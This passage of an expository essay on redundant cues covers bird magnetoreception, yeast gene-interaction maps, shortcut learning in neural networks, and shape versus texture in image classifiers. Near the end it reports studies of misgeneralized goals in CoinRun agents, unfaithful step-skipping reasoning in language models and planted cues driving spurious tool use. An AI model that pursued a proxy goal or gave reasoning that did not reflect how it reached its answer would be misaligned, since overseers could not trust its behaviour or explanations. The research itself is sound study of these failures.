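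It was also unclear whether the magnets worked, so Packmor and colleagues tested them on caged reed warblers, small songbirds that hop in the direction they want to migrate. The magnets weighed about a tenth of a gram and, at a distance of two centimetres, added about 83,000 nanoteslas to a natural field of about 48,800. In the first experiment, 17 birds that could not see the sky generally faced the right way for the season without magnets, but became disoriented with them. In the second, 18 birds wore magnets throughout and could see the night sky in half of the tests. When the stars were visible, the results no longer showed the disruption. The magnets therefore do remove the magnetic cue, at least in these birds, and a null result under an open sky is not evidence that the magnets failed.

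### Removing the sensor

More recently, researchers tried to remove a magnetic sensor instead of jamming it. *Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions* (Lisowski, Quetting and colleagues, 2026) proposed that pigeons need certain immune cells in the liver, called macrophages, to find magnetic direction. These cells take in old red blood cells and accumulate their iron. A drug can temporarily destroy them.

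In the passages that *Pigeon Nav Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes from the paper, the researchers trained 34 pigeons to fly home over a 19-kilometre route. When forecasters expected complete cloud cover the next day, the researchers gave 18 randomly chosen birds the drug and the other 16 a control injection. All 16 control birds got home within 70 minutes, and none of the 18 treated birds got home that day. If the drug had no effect and 16 birds would have got home regardless, the chance that those 16 would be exactly the controls is about one in 2.2 billion. Once the sun came out, the treated birds flew home normally.

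The sunny flights are good evidence that the drug didn't make the birds too ill to fly. But a slightly sick pigeon might manage an easy route in sunshine and fail when navigation becomes harder. A drug that made the birds equally unwell but spared these cells would be a useful control.

National Geographic's *How do pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field?* (2026) reports that the researchers don't yet know how the cells detect the field or which nerves carry the signal. It also quotes two commentators who think other organs may play a part. If the drug spared another magnetic organ, that organ is probably not a complete backup for the liver, because the treated birds failed to find their way under the clouds. Pigeons may still need both organs, or use them for different tasks.

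These experiments also don't show what an untreated pigeon does on a sunny day. It might combine the two compasses, or it might follow the sun and ignore the magnetic field. As with the general's and the major's orders, an experimenter has to make the cues disagree to find out. Artificial lighting can do this by shifting a pigeon's internal clock by six hours, so that the bird misreads the sun by about 90° while the magnetic field still gives the right direction. Holland and colleagues say that the sun compass has been shown to dominate in sunny conditions. In that case, the magnetic field is a backup for the sun.

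### Deleting genes in pairs

Geneticists face the same problem on a larger scale. Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) report in *Systematic analysis of complex genetic interactions* that deleting any one of about 1,000 genes kills the cell, and deleting any one of another 1,000 or so slows its growth in standard laboratory conditions. Deleting any one of the remaining 4,000 or so has little visible effect. Some of these genes may matter only at another temperature or on different food, but others have backups.

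Two deletions are synthetically lethal if a cell survives either one alone but dies with both. Cancer researchers look for such pairs because many tumours have lost a gene that healthy cells still have. A drug that blocks the gene's partner could kill the tumour and spare the healthy cells. The tumour's mutation removes the backup, as the clouds did in the pigeon experiments.

Most combined effects are less extreme than death, so geneticists measure how well each mutant grows compared with normal yeast. Let f_i be the growth of a cell without gene i, f_j the growth without gene j, and f_ij the growth without both. The interaction is

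ε_ij = f_ij − f_i f_j.

If one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 and the other to 0.8, the expected growth of the double mutant is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it actually grows at 0.5, the interaction is −0.22. The interaction formula used earlier for cues assumes that separate effects add up, whereas this one assumes that they multiply. For a double mutant that grows at 0.72, the additive formula gives an interaction of 0.02 and the multiplicative formula gives zero. For two perfect backups, both formulas give −1.

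In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) applied this test to most of the yeast genome. They used robots to cross strains and built more than 23 million double mutants, which exceeds yeast's total of about 18 million gene pairs because some pairs appear more than once. Because a cell can't live without its essential genes, they weakened those with temperature-sensitive mutations instead of deleting them.

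They found about 550,000 negative interactions, where the double mutant grew worse than expected, and about 350,000 positive ones, where it grew better. The average gene had a negative interaction with about 2% of the genes tested. Synthetic lethality is much rarer. Kuzmin and colleagues put the number of synthetically lethal pairs among nonessential genes at about 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand of the possible pairs.

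A negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that one gene backs up the other. Proteins often work together in groups called complexes, and 63% of gene pairs in the same essential complex interacted negatively. A more likely explanation for these pairs is that the cell can tolerate one slightly faulty protein in an essential complex but not two. In nonessential complexes, the double mutant often grew about as well as either single mutant, because the first deletion had already broken the complex and the second did little further harm. Even with a complete map of pairwise interactions, a geneticist needs to know what two genes do before calling them redundant.

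### Standing duplicates and compensation

When yeast survives the deletion of a gene, the backup may have been active all along, or it may have become active only after the deletion. Suppose a cell needs 50 units of a protein, and either of two genes can supply them.

| Kind of backup | Gene A makes | Gene B makes | B makes after the loss of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing duplicate | 50 | 50 | 50 |
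| compensation | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With both kinds of backup, the cell survives the loss of either gene but dies if it loses both, a pattern called synthetic lethality. But the two kinds involve different causation. If both genes are active and their proteins share the work, the cell's survival is overdetermined. If A supplies all the protein and its activity keeps B switched off, A alone keeps the cell alive, which is a case of preemption.

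Timing alone doesn't determine which category applies. A standing duplicate can also be a preempted backup, as when A's protein uses up all the raw material before B's can reach it. Compensation can also be partial. If B already makes 30 units and increases to 50 after A is lost, it resembles Jane, who gave Bob part of a lethal dose when Julie gave him a whole one.

One experiment, based on the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, is to delete A while holding B at its original level. If B is a standing duplicate, the cell lives because B still makes 50 units. If B normally compensates for the loss of A, the cell dies because B can't increase, so A counts as a cause by itself. Researchers could also switch A off suddenly and watch the cell before B has time to respond. A cell that compensates should falter and then recover, while one with a standing duplicate should carry on. The yeast maps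 can't be used to distinguish these cases because they measure the size of whole colonies, long after any compensation would have begun. Researchers who switch off parts of neural networks have to make a similar distinction, because some networks show self-repair.

### Deleting genes in threes

Testing in pairs can miss genes with several backups, just as it misses cues with several copies. Costanzo and colleagues found fewer interactions than usual among one large class of transporter genes, which belong to redundant families.

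Kuzmin and colleagues therefore went on to triple mutants. They started with 182 pairs of genes and combined each pair with mutations in a further set of genes, chosen to represent the rest of the genome. To find effects that no pair could explain, they subtracted the pairwise interactions:

τ_ijk = f_ijk − f_i f_j f_k − ε_ij f_k − ε_ik f_j − ε_jk f_i.

If any one of three genes is enough for normal growth, every single and double mutant has a relative growth rate of 1 and the triple mutant has a rate of 0, so the three-gene interaction τ is −1. If genes i and j are synthetically lethal and k is irrelevant, the triple mutant also dies, but the pairwise interaction ε_ij is −1 and already accounts for the death, so τ is 0.

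| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| mutants tested | 410,399 | 195,666 |
| negative interactions found | 9,363 | 3,196 |
| share of mutants tested | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| possible combinations in yeast | 18 million | 36 billion |
| estimated negative interactions in yeast | about 600,000 | about 100 million |

About two-thirds of the three-way interactions made an existing pairwise interaction worse. The remaining third, roughly one in 180 of the triple mutants, involved genes with no pairwise interaction in the experiment, so a search by pairs would have missed them. Three-way interactions were about 25% weaker on average than pairwise ones.

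The estimate of 100 million is probably too low, because it covers only about a quarter of the possible triples. It is also a poor guide to genes with several copies, since Kuzmin and colleagues mostly chose genes without duplicates. They estimated from a detailed check of one pair of genes that their test misses about 40% of real three-way interactions and that about 20% of its positive results are false. So three genes may interact even when the triple mutant grows as expected.

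### Choosing which combinations to test

Testing all 36 billion triples would take about 184,000 studies of this size, so geneticists have to choose which ones to test. Knowing what the genes do helps a great deal when choosing pairs. Among essential genes whose proteins bind to each other, half of the pairs interacted negatively, about ten times the usual rate for essential genes.

The map of pairwise interactions was the best guide to three-way interactions. Kuzmin and colleagues found more three-way interactions when the first two genes had similar patterns of pairwise interactions across the genome. The correlation was 0.41, so similarity explained about 17% of the variation. About 22% of the starting pairs yielded 51% of the three-way interactions. A researcher who could identify those pairs in advance and tested only them would find more than twice as many interactions per test, but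 would miss about half of all the interactions.

The assumption behind ProxySPEX, that larger interactions come with smaller ones, would have been right for about two-thirds of the three-way interactions in yeast.

Researchers can also use results from one organism to choose experiments in another. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* (2019) shortlists human gene pairs to test in the search for cancer treatments. The researchers took the strongest negative interactions from the yeast map and kept those in which each yeast gene had exactly one human counterpart. This left 10,419 pairs among 1,009 human genes, about 2% of the pairs those genes could form. The one-to-one rule makes the translation from yeast more reliable, but it excludes yeast genes with several human counterparts, and those counterparts are obvious candidates for backing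 each other up.

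## Networks trained on cues that always agree

Researchers who train neural networks can choose which cues to put in the data, so they know exactly which parts of an input carry the signal, whereas geneticists studying yeast have to work with the redundancy that evolved.

When two cues predict the label equally well, a network might learn both or only the easier one. Editing one cue at a time correctly shows which cue the network uses if it learned only one, but can mislead if it learned both, because each cue can compensate for the other.

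### Preferring the easier cue

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one dataset, either shape or colour alone was enough to predict the label, and in another, either shape or texture was. They trained networks on these pictures, then fitted linear classifiers to read each property from the networks' internal activity. Colour was always much easier to read than shape, and shape than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order, so the preference seems to depend largely on what a network can already extract before training. Training sometimes made the less readable property even harder to read, although it predicted the label perfectly.

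A network may not use everything that a classifier can read from it, so a second experiment tested use directly. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits held an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half held a hard cue, which requires several layers. To measure reliance on one cue, Hermann and Lampinen made the other uninformative. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time.

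Part of the reason may be that networks learn hard cues later. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the easy cue no longer dominated a network's internal activity when the network had trained on the hard cue first and the analysis counted every input pattern relevant to that cue.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme preference. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the two classes needs. For the simplest cue, positive numbers mean one class and negative numbers the other. For the complex cues, the classes alternate in five or seven bands. Some inputs held one simple cue and 249 complex ones, and any one of the 250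 was enough to classify the input perfectly.

To test reliance, they shuffled a cue's values among the examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling all 249 complex cues together left the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks one class above the other, at a perfect 1.0. Shuffling only the simple cue lowered it to 0.5, no better than chance, although the 249 complex cues still predicted the label. Networks trained without the simple cue used the complex cues and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues weren't too hard to learn.

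The same happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly, but shuffling the vehicles left even the networks' logits essentially unchanged. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Shuffling can't detect every backup, because it puts the cues in conflict but never removes the digit. A network that uses the vehicle only when the digit is missing would give the same results as one that never uses the vehicle. Blanking out the digit would distinguish them. Shah and colleagues found other evidence against a hidden backup in small networks trained on the synthetic data. They mapped the boundary between the classes and found that it depended only on the simple cue. They also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and a similar dataset,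 that training barely changes the complex cue's weights from their starting values.

Editing one cue at a time works well when a network is this extreme, but the result may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and vehicles and ranks the components of networks by strength. By concentrating on the top-ranked components, it finds networks that do use the vehicles.

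### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed it into a theory of why networks neglect useful cues. It works as follows:

1. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. Each example then adjusts the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label.
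2. At the start this probability is about one half for every example, so the weights of all useful cues grow. Those of the strongest cue grow fastest.
3. Before long the strongest cue is enough to make the network confident, and the probability of the wrong label falls close to zero.
4. Adjustments to the weaker cue's weights shrink by the same factor, so those weights almost stop growing, however well the cue predicts the label.

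Suppose a linear model is trained on two cues that always agree, and cue A's value is three times cue B's. Both weights start at zero. A's weight grows three times as fast as B's and multiplies a value three times as large, so A contributes nine times as much to the logit. The table shows the two contributions if training stops when the logit reaches 5. By then, the probability the model assigns to the wrong label has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007.

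| Size of A relative to B | A's share of the logit | B's share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

Without A, cue B would have supplied all 5. Pezeshki and colleagues define A as starving B if making A stronger reduces the trained network's response to B. They proved that this happens between two linked features of unequal strength, using an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its weights.

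Despite starvation, the network still relies partly on B in every row. If "yes" requires a logit above zero, setting either cue to zero never changes the label. At a ratio of three, removing A leaves a logit of 0.5, which is still a "yes", though with a probability of only 0.62. A tester who recorded only labels would therefore miss the network's reliance on even the dominant cue.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes large logits so that learning one cue interferes less with learning another. They tested it by training networks to tell coloured handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

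The network trained with the remedy still used colour. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the misleading colour, both networks followed it and were right 9.4% of the time. With the digits present, the decoupled network could usually classify them correctly despite the colour, so it had learned to use the digits in addition to colour.

This experiment is weaker evidence that ordinary training neglects equally good cues. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label at most 75% of the time, less often than the colour did in training. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the methods on the test environment, and they present the results only as a probe of what spectral decoupling can do.

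### Predictivity and availability

A network may favour a cue because it is more reliable or because it is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the probability that the cue points to the right label. Availability covers whatever else makes a network likely to use the cue, such as its size or how often it is repeated in the input.

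In one study, researchers generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger number. After training, they tested each network on 900 inputs in a full factorial design, with 30 values of each cue instead of two.

Their measure of reliance is +1 if the output follows only the shortcut and −1 if it follows only the core cue. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier, and it was 0.53 for one example network. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, networks relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core cue. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

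Linear networks had very little bias toward the more available cue, whereas the linear model in the table above favours the larger cue. This is probably because the cues in the table never disagree, while those in the data from Hermann and colleagues sometimes do. A linear model can learn from the examples where the cues disagree to correct for the difference in size. Hermann and colleagues also proved, using an approximation for wide networks with one hidden layer, that a standard nonlinear network always favours the more available of two equally predictive cues.

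In images, larger objects can be more available to a network. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, an image network relied more on the larger object, even if its colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds against land or water, enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made networks more accurate when the background was misleading.

The amount of training data also affects which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus any extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's poor predictions. For example, a colour rule might take 100 bits to state and 0.3 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1.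 The colour rule then gives the shorter description up to 4,500 examples, and the shape rule does after that. Marty and colleagues planted a shape, a colour and a watermark in images of digits, and the networks switched between cues in the order the theory predicts.

But if two cues always agree, both rules predict equally well and need the same number of extra bits per example, so the simpler rule needs fewer bits in total however many examples there are. On this theory, more data of the same kind would never lead the networks that Shah and colleagues trained to use the vehicle.

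The type of network may matter too. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) planted cues that depend on whether an odd number of certain bits are 1, and made them harder by lengthening the string of bits. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, coped better with unreliable cues than simpler networks did, but had more trouble learning complex ones. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, which might also explain these results.

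The order of training also affects which cue a network relies on. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks that saw a highly predictive texture early in training often failed when the texture later became misleading or disappeared. Making the texture less predictive at the start reduced or delayed reliance on it, but further training on data where the texture was predictive quickly undid the benefit.

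### Two shortcuts in one picture

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, an image dataset with two planted shortcuts: the background and an object on the right of the picture. The network has to classify the car in the centre as an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a pickup truck or van. The backgrounds include alleys and forest roads, and the objects include fire hydrants and cows.

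The training set has 8,000 pictures, half of each type. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the pictures, independently of each other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25%, or 20 pictures.

With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on test pictures weighted to match the training mix. It was 15.3 points lower when only the background disagreed with the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did. The table converts these gaps to accuracies, and the figure in its first row is calculated from the others.

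| Background | Object | Share of training pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | agrees | 90.25% | about 99.2% |
| disagrees | agrees | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| agrees | disagrees | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| disagrees | disagrees | 0.25% | 28.4% |

A tester who changed one cue at a time would find that both matter. But a tester who added the two gaps would expect a combined loss of about 27 points, when the real loss is 69. The interaction is about −41 points, which suggests redundancy.

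The interaction almost disappears when measured in log-odds. A misleading background lowers the log-odds of a right answer by 3.3, a misleading object lowers them by 3.0, and both together lower them by 5.7, a little less than the sum. We would expect this if the network adds up evidence from the car, the background and the object, and the two shortcuts together usually outweigh the car. This calculation is rough because it uses average accuracies instead of the network's own logits.

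These networks used both shortcuts, while those trained on digits and vehicles used only the digit, probably because the digit always matched the label. Once a network had learned the digit, it had almost no error left from which to learn anything else. In UrbanCars, a network that follows the background is wrong on one picture in twenty, and those pictures keep producing large adjustments to other weights. The UrbanCars networks still learned the background first. After one pass through the training data, their predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%.

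### Training one shortcut away

Many methods for reducing reliance on a shortcut need each training picture to be labelled with the shortcut, such as the type of background. Li and colleagues gave these methods labels for only one of the two shortcuts. One method, SUBG, resamples the training pictures so that the labelled shortcut no longer predicts the type of car. The table compares SUBG and another method, DI, with ordinary training.

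| Method | Shortcut labelled | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| DI | background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| SUBG | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| DI | object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| SUBG | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

In every case the gap for the labelled shortcut vanished and the gap for the other shortcut more than doubled. A tester who checked only the labelled shortcut would report complete success. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, because reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Gradient starvation could explain this. When the background stops predicting the label, it no longer makes the network confident, and the remaining errors strengthen the weights for the object.

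However, the object gap could also widen even if the network used the object no more than before. In the ordinary network, the background served as a backup. A misleading object lowered performance by 13 points when the background was right and by 54 points when it was wrong. If training removes the background as a cue, a misleading object should lower performance by an amount between these two figures, even if the object's weight stays the same.

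We can estimate how large the gap would be by assuming that the log-odds add up and setting the background's contribution to zero. This gives an object gap of about 33 points, compared with 27 and 36 for the two methods with background labels. Setting the object's contribution to zero instead gives a background gap of about 37 points. DI's was 36, but SUBG's was 60, much too large to be explained by the loss of a backup. So SUBG probably increased the network's use of the background, while the other three wider gaps may mostly reflect the loss of a backup.

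Correcting for both shortcuts together works better. With labels for both, DI reduced all three gaps to 2.2 points or less, although overall accuracy fell to 89.0%. Li and colleagues' own method requires knowing only which kinds of shortcut are present. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and combines the layers' predictions. With this method, the gaps were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, and overall accuracy was 96.7%.

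### The coin and the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, cues that always agree can correspond to different goals. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going to the coin, going to the wall and moving right all earned the reward.

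They then changed the levels. They also ran a similar test in a maze where the agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line.

| Test | Goals it separates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| coin in a random place | the coin, or the end of the level | the agent usually ignores the coin and goes to the end |
| end wall that the agent can pass through | reaching the wall, or moving right | the agent passes through it all 114 times |
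| maze with a yellow gem and a red line | yellow things, or lines | the agent goes to the gem 89% of the time |

Moving the coin doesn't separate reaching the wall from moving right, because both lead to the end of the level, so the second test was needed to tell them apart. The maze result matches the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in image networks.

Counting coins would have been misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later test of the same kind, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it in 55.50%. The difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, and when the trained agent missed a coin, it kept moving to the right.

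Moving the coin also puts the two cues in conflict, so the test shows which one the agent follows but can't rule out that the coin is a backup. Langosco and colleagues learned more about this by examining the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward. They compared its estimates at several stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic didn't rely on it in any of the settings tested. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, although the agent itself walked straight through, so two parts of the same system had learned different cues.

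Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. But in UrbanCars, each shortcut was wrong in 5% of the training pictures and the networks still relied heavily on both, so a share of exceptions that is enough for one task can be too small for another.

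### Planted cues in language models

Researchers have also begun to plant cues in the training of language models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes models that learned to solve arithmetic problems by writing out the steps. In some problems, one number had a special value that was a clue to the answer, so the models had two ways to find it. Throughout training, models skipped steps more on these problems than on others.

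*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that can search the web or run Python code. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added a tag that looks like a web index entry to some factual questions, for which searching is useful. In those questions, the tag and the content were both cues to search. To separate the two cues, the researchers put the tag on mathematics problems, where a search is unnecessary. The study's measure of search use rose by 19.9 on one set of problems and by 39.2 on another.

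The reverse experiment mostly failed. Planting code-related tags in mathematics training problems, where running code is useful, barely increased the use of Python on factual questions. The largest rise was 3.8, although the tags were as unevenly distributed as before. During training, the agents had steadily improved on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics. A model may learn a planted cue only where it is still improving. If so, a researcher who had tried only the mathematics tags would have wrongly concluded that these agents don't pick up such cues.

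## Removing cues from images and documents

Ordinary photographs and documents also contain redundant cues, but nobody added them deliberately, so a tester has to find them before removing them. Either a cat's outline or its fur is usually enough to identify it, and an annual report may give the company's profit in a table, a chart and a summary.

### Texture against shape

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. They made these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. The classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard type at the time, trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The CNNs usually named the object that supplied the texture, while people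 usually named the one that supplied the shape. Many researchers accepted the conclusion that CNNs are biased towards texture.

The usual score for this test is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. It ignores all other answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network naming the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore gets the same score as one naming them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose from all their labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so they named neither in about three-quarters of the images.

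Even with better images, the test would have the same limit as moving the coin in CoinRun, because the model may still use the losing cue as a backup.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead weakened one cue at a time and left the others still indicating the same category. They used 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and they suppressed colour by turning the pictures grey.

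The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and two versions of ResNet50, a widely used CNN, kept after each edit. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

| Cue suppressed | ResNet50, standard training | ResNet50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| global shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

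Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. They add that modern training greatly reduces the reliance on local shape.

But smoothing away the texture leaves the shape in the picture. The 80% shows that the standard network usually doesn't need texture when it has shape and colour, but not how many of those answers it could also have reached from texture.

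We can put limits on this number by combining two rows of the table. We assume that each edit removes its cue completely, that an edit never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and that colour is never enough alone. The standard network keeps 79.5% of its right answers without texture and 27.6% without local shape. These figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the right answers survive both edits when each is made separately, and at most 27.6% do. For those answers, texture and local shape can each substitute for the other.

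| Role of texture in the standard network's right answers | Share |
|---|---|
| the answer fails without it | 20.5% |
| it and local shape back each other up | 7–28% |
| it makes no difference | 52–72% |

On these assumptions, the network relies on texture for 28% to 48% of its right answers, while the single edit alone gives 20.5%. The same calculation for local shape gives 80% to 100%. Accounting for backups could therefore more than double the estimate for texture, but local shape would still rank higher.

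The single edits are much less informative for the network with modern training. At least 48% of its answers survive either edit, so it may rely on texture for 62% to 75% of them, while the single edit reveals only 13%. The network may hold up better when local shape is removed because it has learned to use texture as well, not because it uses local shape less. Either cue could then make up for the loss of the other. Burgert and colleagues similarly suggest that modern training may encourage networks to use a broader range of features.

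The choice of photographs probably makes backup cues more common. Most of the 800 were pictures that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently, and a network is likely to be most confident when several cues agree. Across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Telling 1,000 categories apart is also harder than telling 16 apart, so the choice of photographs may explain only part of the larger loss of accuracy.

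### Leaving only one cue

Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once, using a ResNet50 they trained on ImageNet and then on smaller collections of photographs. The network was most accurate when only shape remained and less accurate when only texture remained. It lost almost all of its accuracy when only colour remained.

Suppressing two cues at once comes close to an insertion test, because each edited picture keeps one main cue. It rules out the possibility that the network did well without texture only because it still had colour. It also supports the assumption that colour is rarely enough on its own. The original pictures, the three single edits and the three joint edits cover seven of the eight combinations in a full factorial design. The eighth, which suppresses all three cues, would show how much of the signal the edits leave behind.

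Some networks trained from scratch on the smaller collections show more direct evidence of a backup cue. They were less robust than the pretrained networks to mild shuffling but often more robust to severe shuffling, especially on photographs of flowers. Burgert and colleagues take this to mean that these networks rely more on texture and colour as shape deteriorates.

Shuffling the pieces of a picture also adds a grid of lines where their edges meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. About half of the loss could therefore come from the lines. But the lines also interrupt real contours, so some of that half may still come from losing shape. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, the figures were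 91% and 35%, so the lines explain much less of the loss.

### Matching the strength of the edits

A large drop in accuracy can mean that the network relies heavily on a cue, or that the edit was severe. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that this ambiguity undermines the comparison between shape and texture, because nobody knows how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling.

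Their solution is to measure how much each edit damages the differences between categories. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-built measurements. They then calculate J, the spread between the 16 categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

1 − J(edited pictures) / J(original pictures).

An edit's damage score is 0 if it leaves J unchanged and 0.5 if it halves J. Jiang and colleagues blurred the pictures to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape. The warping was smooth, so it avoided the grid lines. They tried both edits at many strengths and compared blurs and warps that had similar damage scores. In these comparisons, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found.

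The reversal depends on whether the damage score is a fair comparison of the two edits. Jiang and colleagues fitted the measurements to the same 800 original pictures, using up to 512 dimensions. With so few pictures for so many dimensions, some of the original separation between categories is probably due to overfitting. A warp that shifts the contents of a picture could then score as severe damage even if the object remains easy to recognize. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on which edits and measurements they chose.

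Matching the strength of the edits also leaves the model another cue to use. A blurred picture still contains shape, and a warped one still contains texture. Researchers disagree about which cue matters more to CNNs, but both sets of experiments show that CNNs use shape and texture.

### Removing a cue partway through the network

Wang and Lu report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after those cues are removed inside the network. Because the cues are not removed from the images themselves, this result is not evidence that the images contain backup cues.

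For each picture, Wang and Lu made a second version without the cue, for example by replacing the background behind a bird. They kept only pairs in which this edit lowered the logit of the predicted class, so they studied only cues that a single edit was enough to detect. They then ran both versions through the network and, at a chosen layer, copied the internal activity at the cue's location from the edited version's run into the original's.

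Suppose the logit is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If copying the activity lowers the logit to 5, it undoes the cue's whole effect and scores 1. If it lowers the logit only to 7.4, it undoes 0.6 of the 3 points and scores 0.2.

Copying undid most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones. In 86% to 93% of pairs, the score stayed low from some layer onwards. The median position of this layer was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. Information from the cue had spread to other locations by the time copying stopped working, and usually well before.

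A network can thus create backups of a cue as it processes a picture. Editing only the cue's location in a late layer would then give a null result, even though the network uses the cue.

### Facts with several copies

Removing cues is in some ways easier with documents than with photographs. A tester can cover a printed number completely, whereas smoothing a photograph only weakens its texture. The tester can also search the document for other places that give the same number.

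Yuan and colleagues divide the information needed to answer a question into fact units, each a single fact such as a company's net income in 2015. A question about a ratio requires two fact units, one for each number. Any part of the document that establishes the fact on its own is an instance of that fact unit. Benchmarks usually mark one or two instances as the source of the answer, and Yuan and colleagues call the other instances copies. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing. A loose copy supports the same conclusion less exactly, for example by saying "about a third" instead of 33%.

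In Yuan and colleagues' main sample, 30 of the 154 questions that depended on specific facts (19.5%) had a strict copy outside the marked source. For 16 of the 30, a copy was in another form, most often a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. When they combined this sample with an earlier one, 54% of questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 4% of questions about tutorials.

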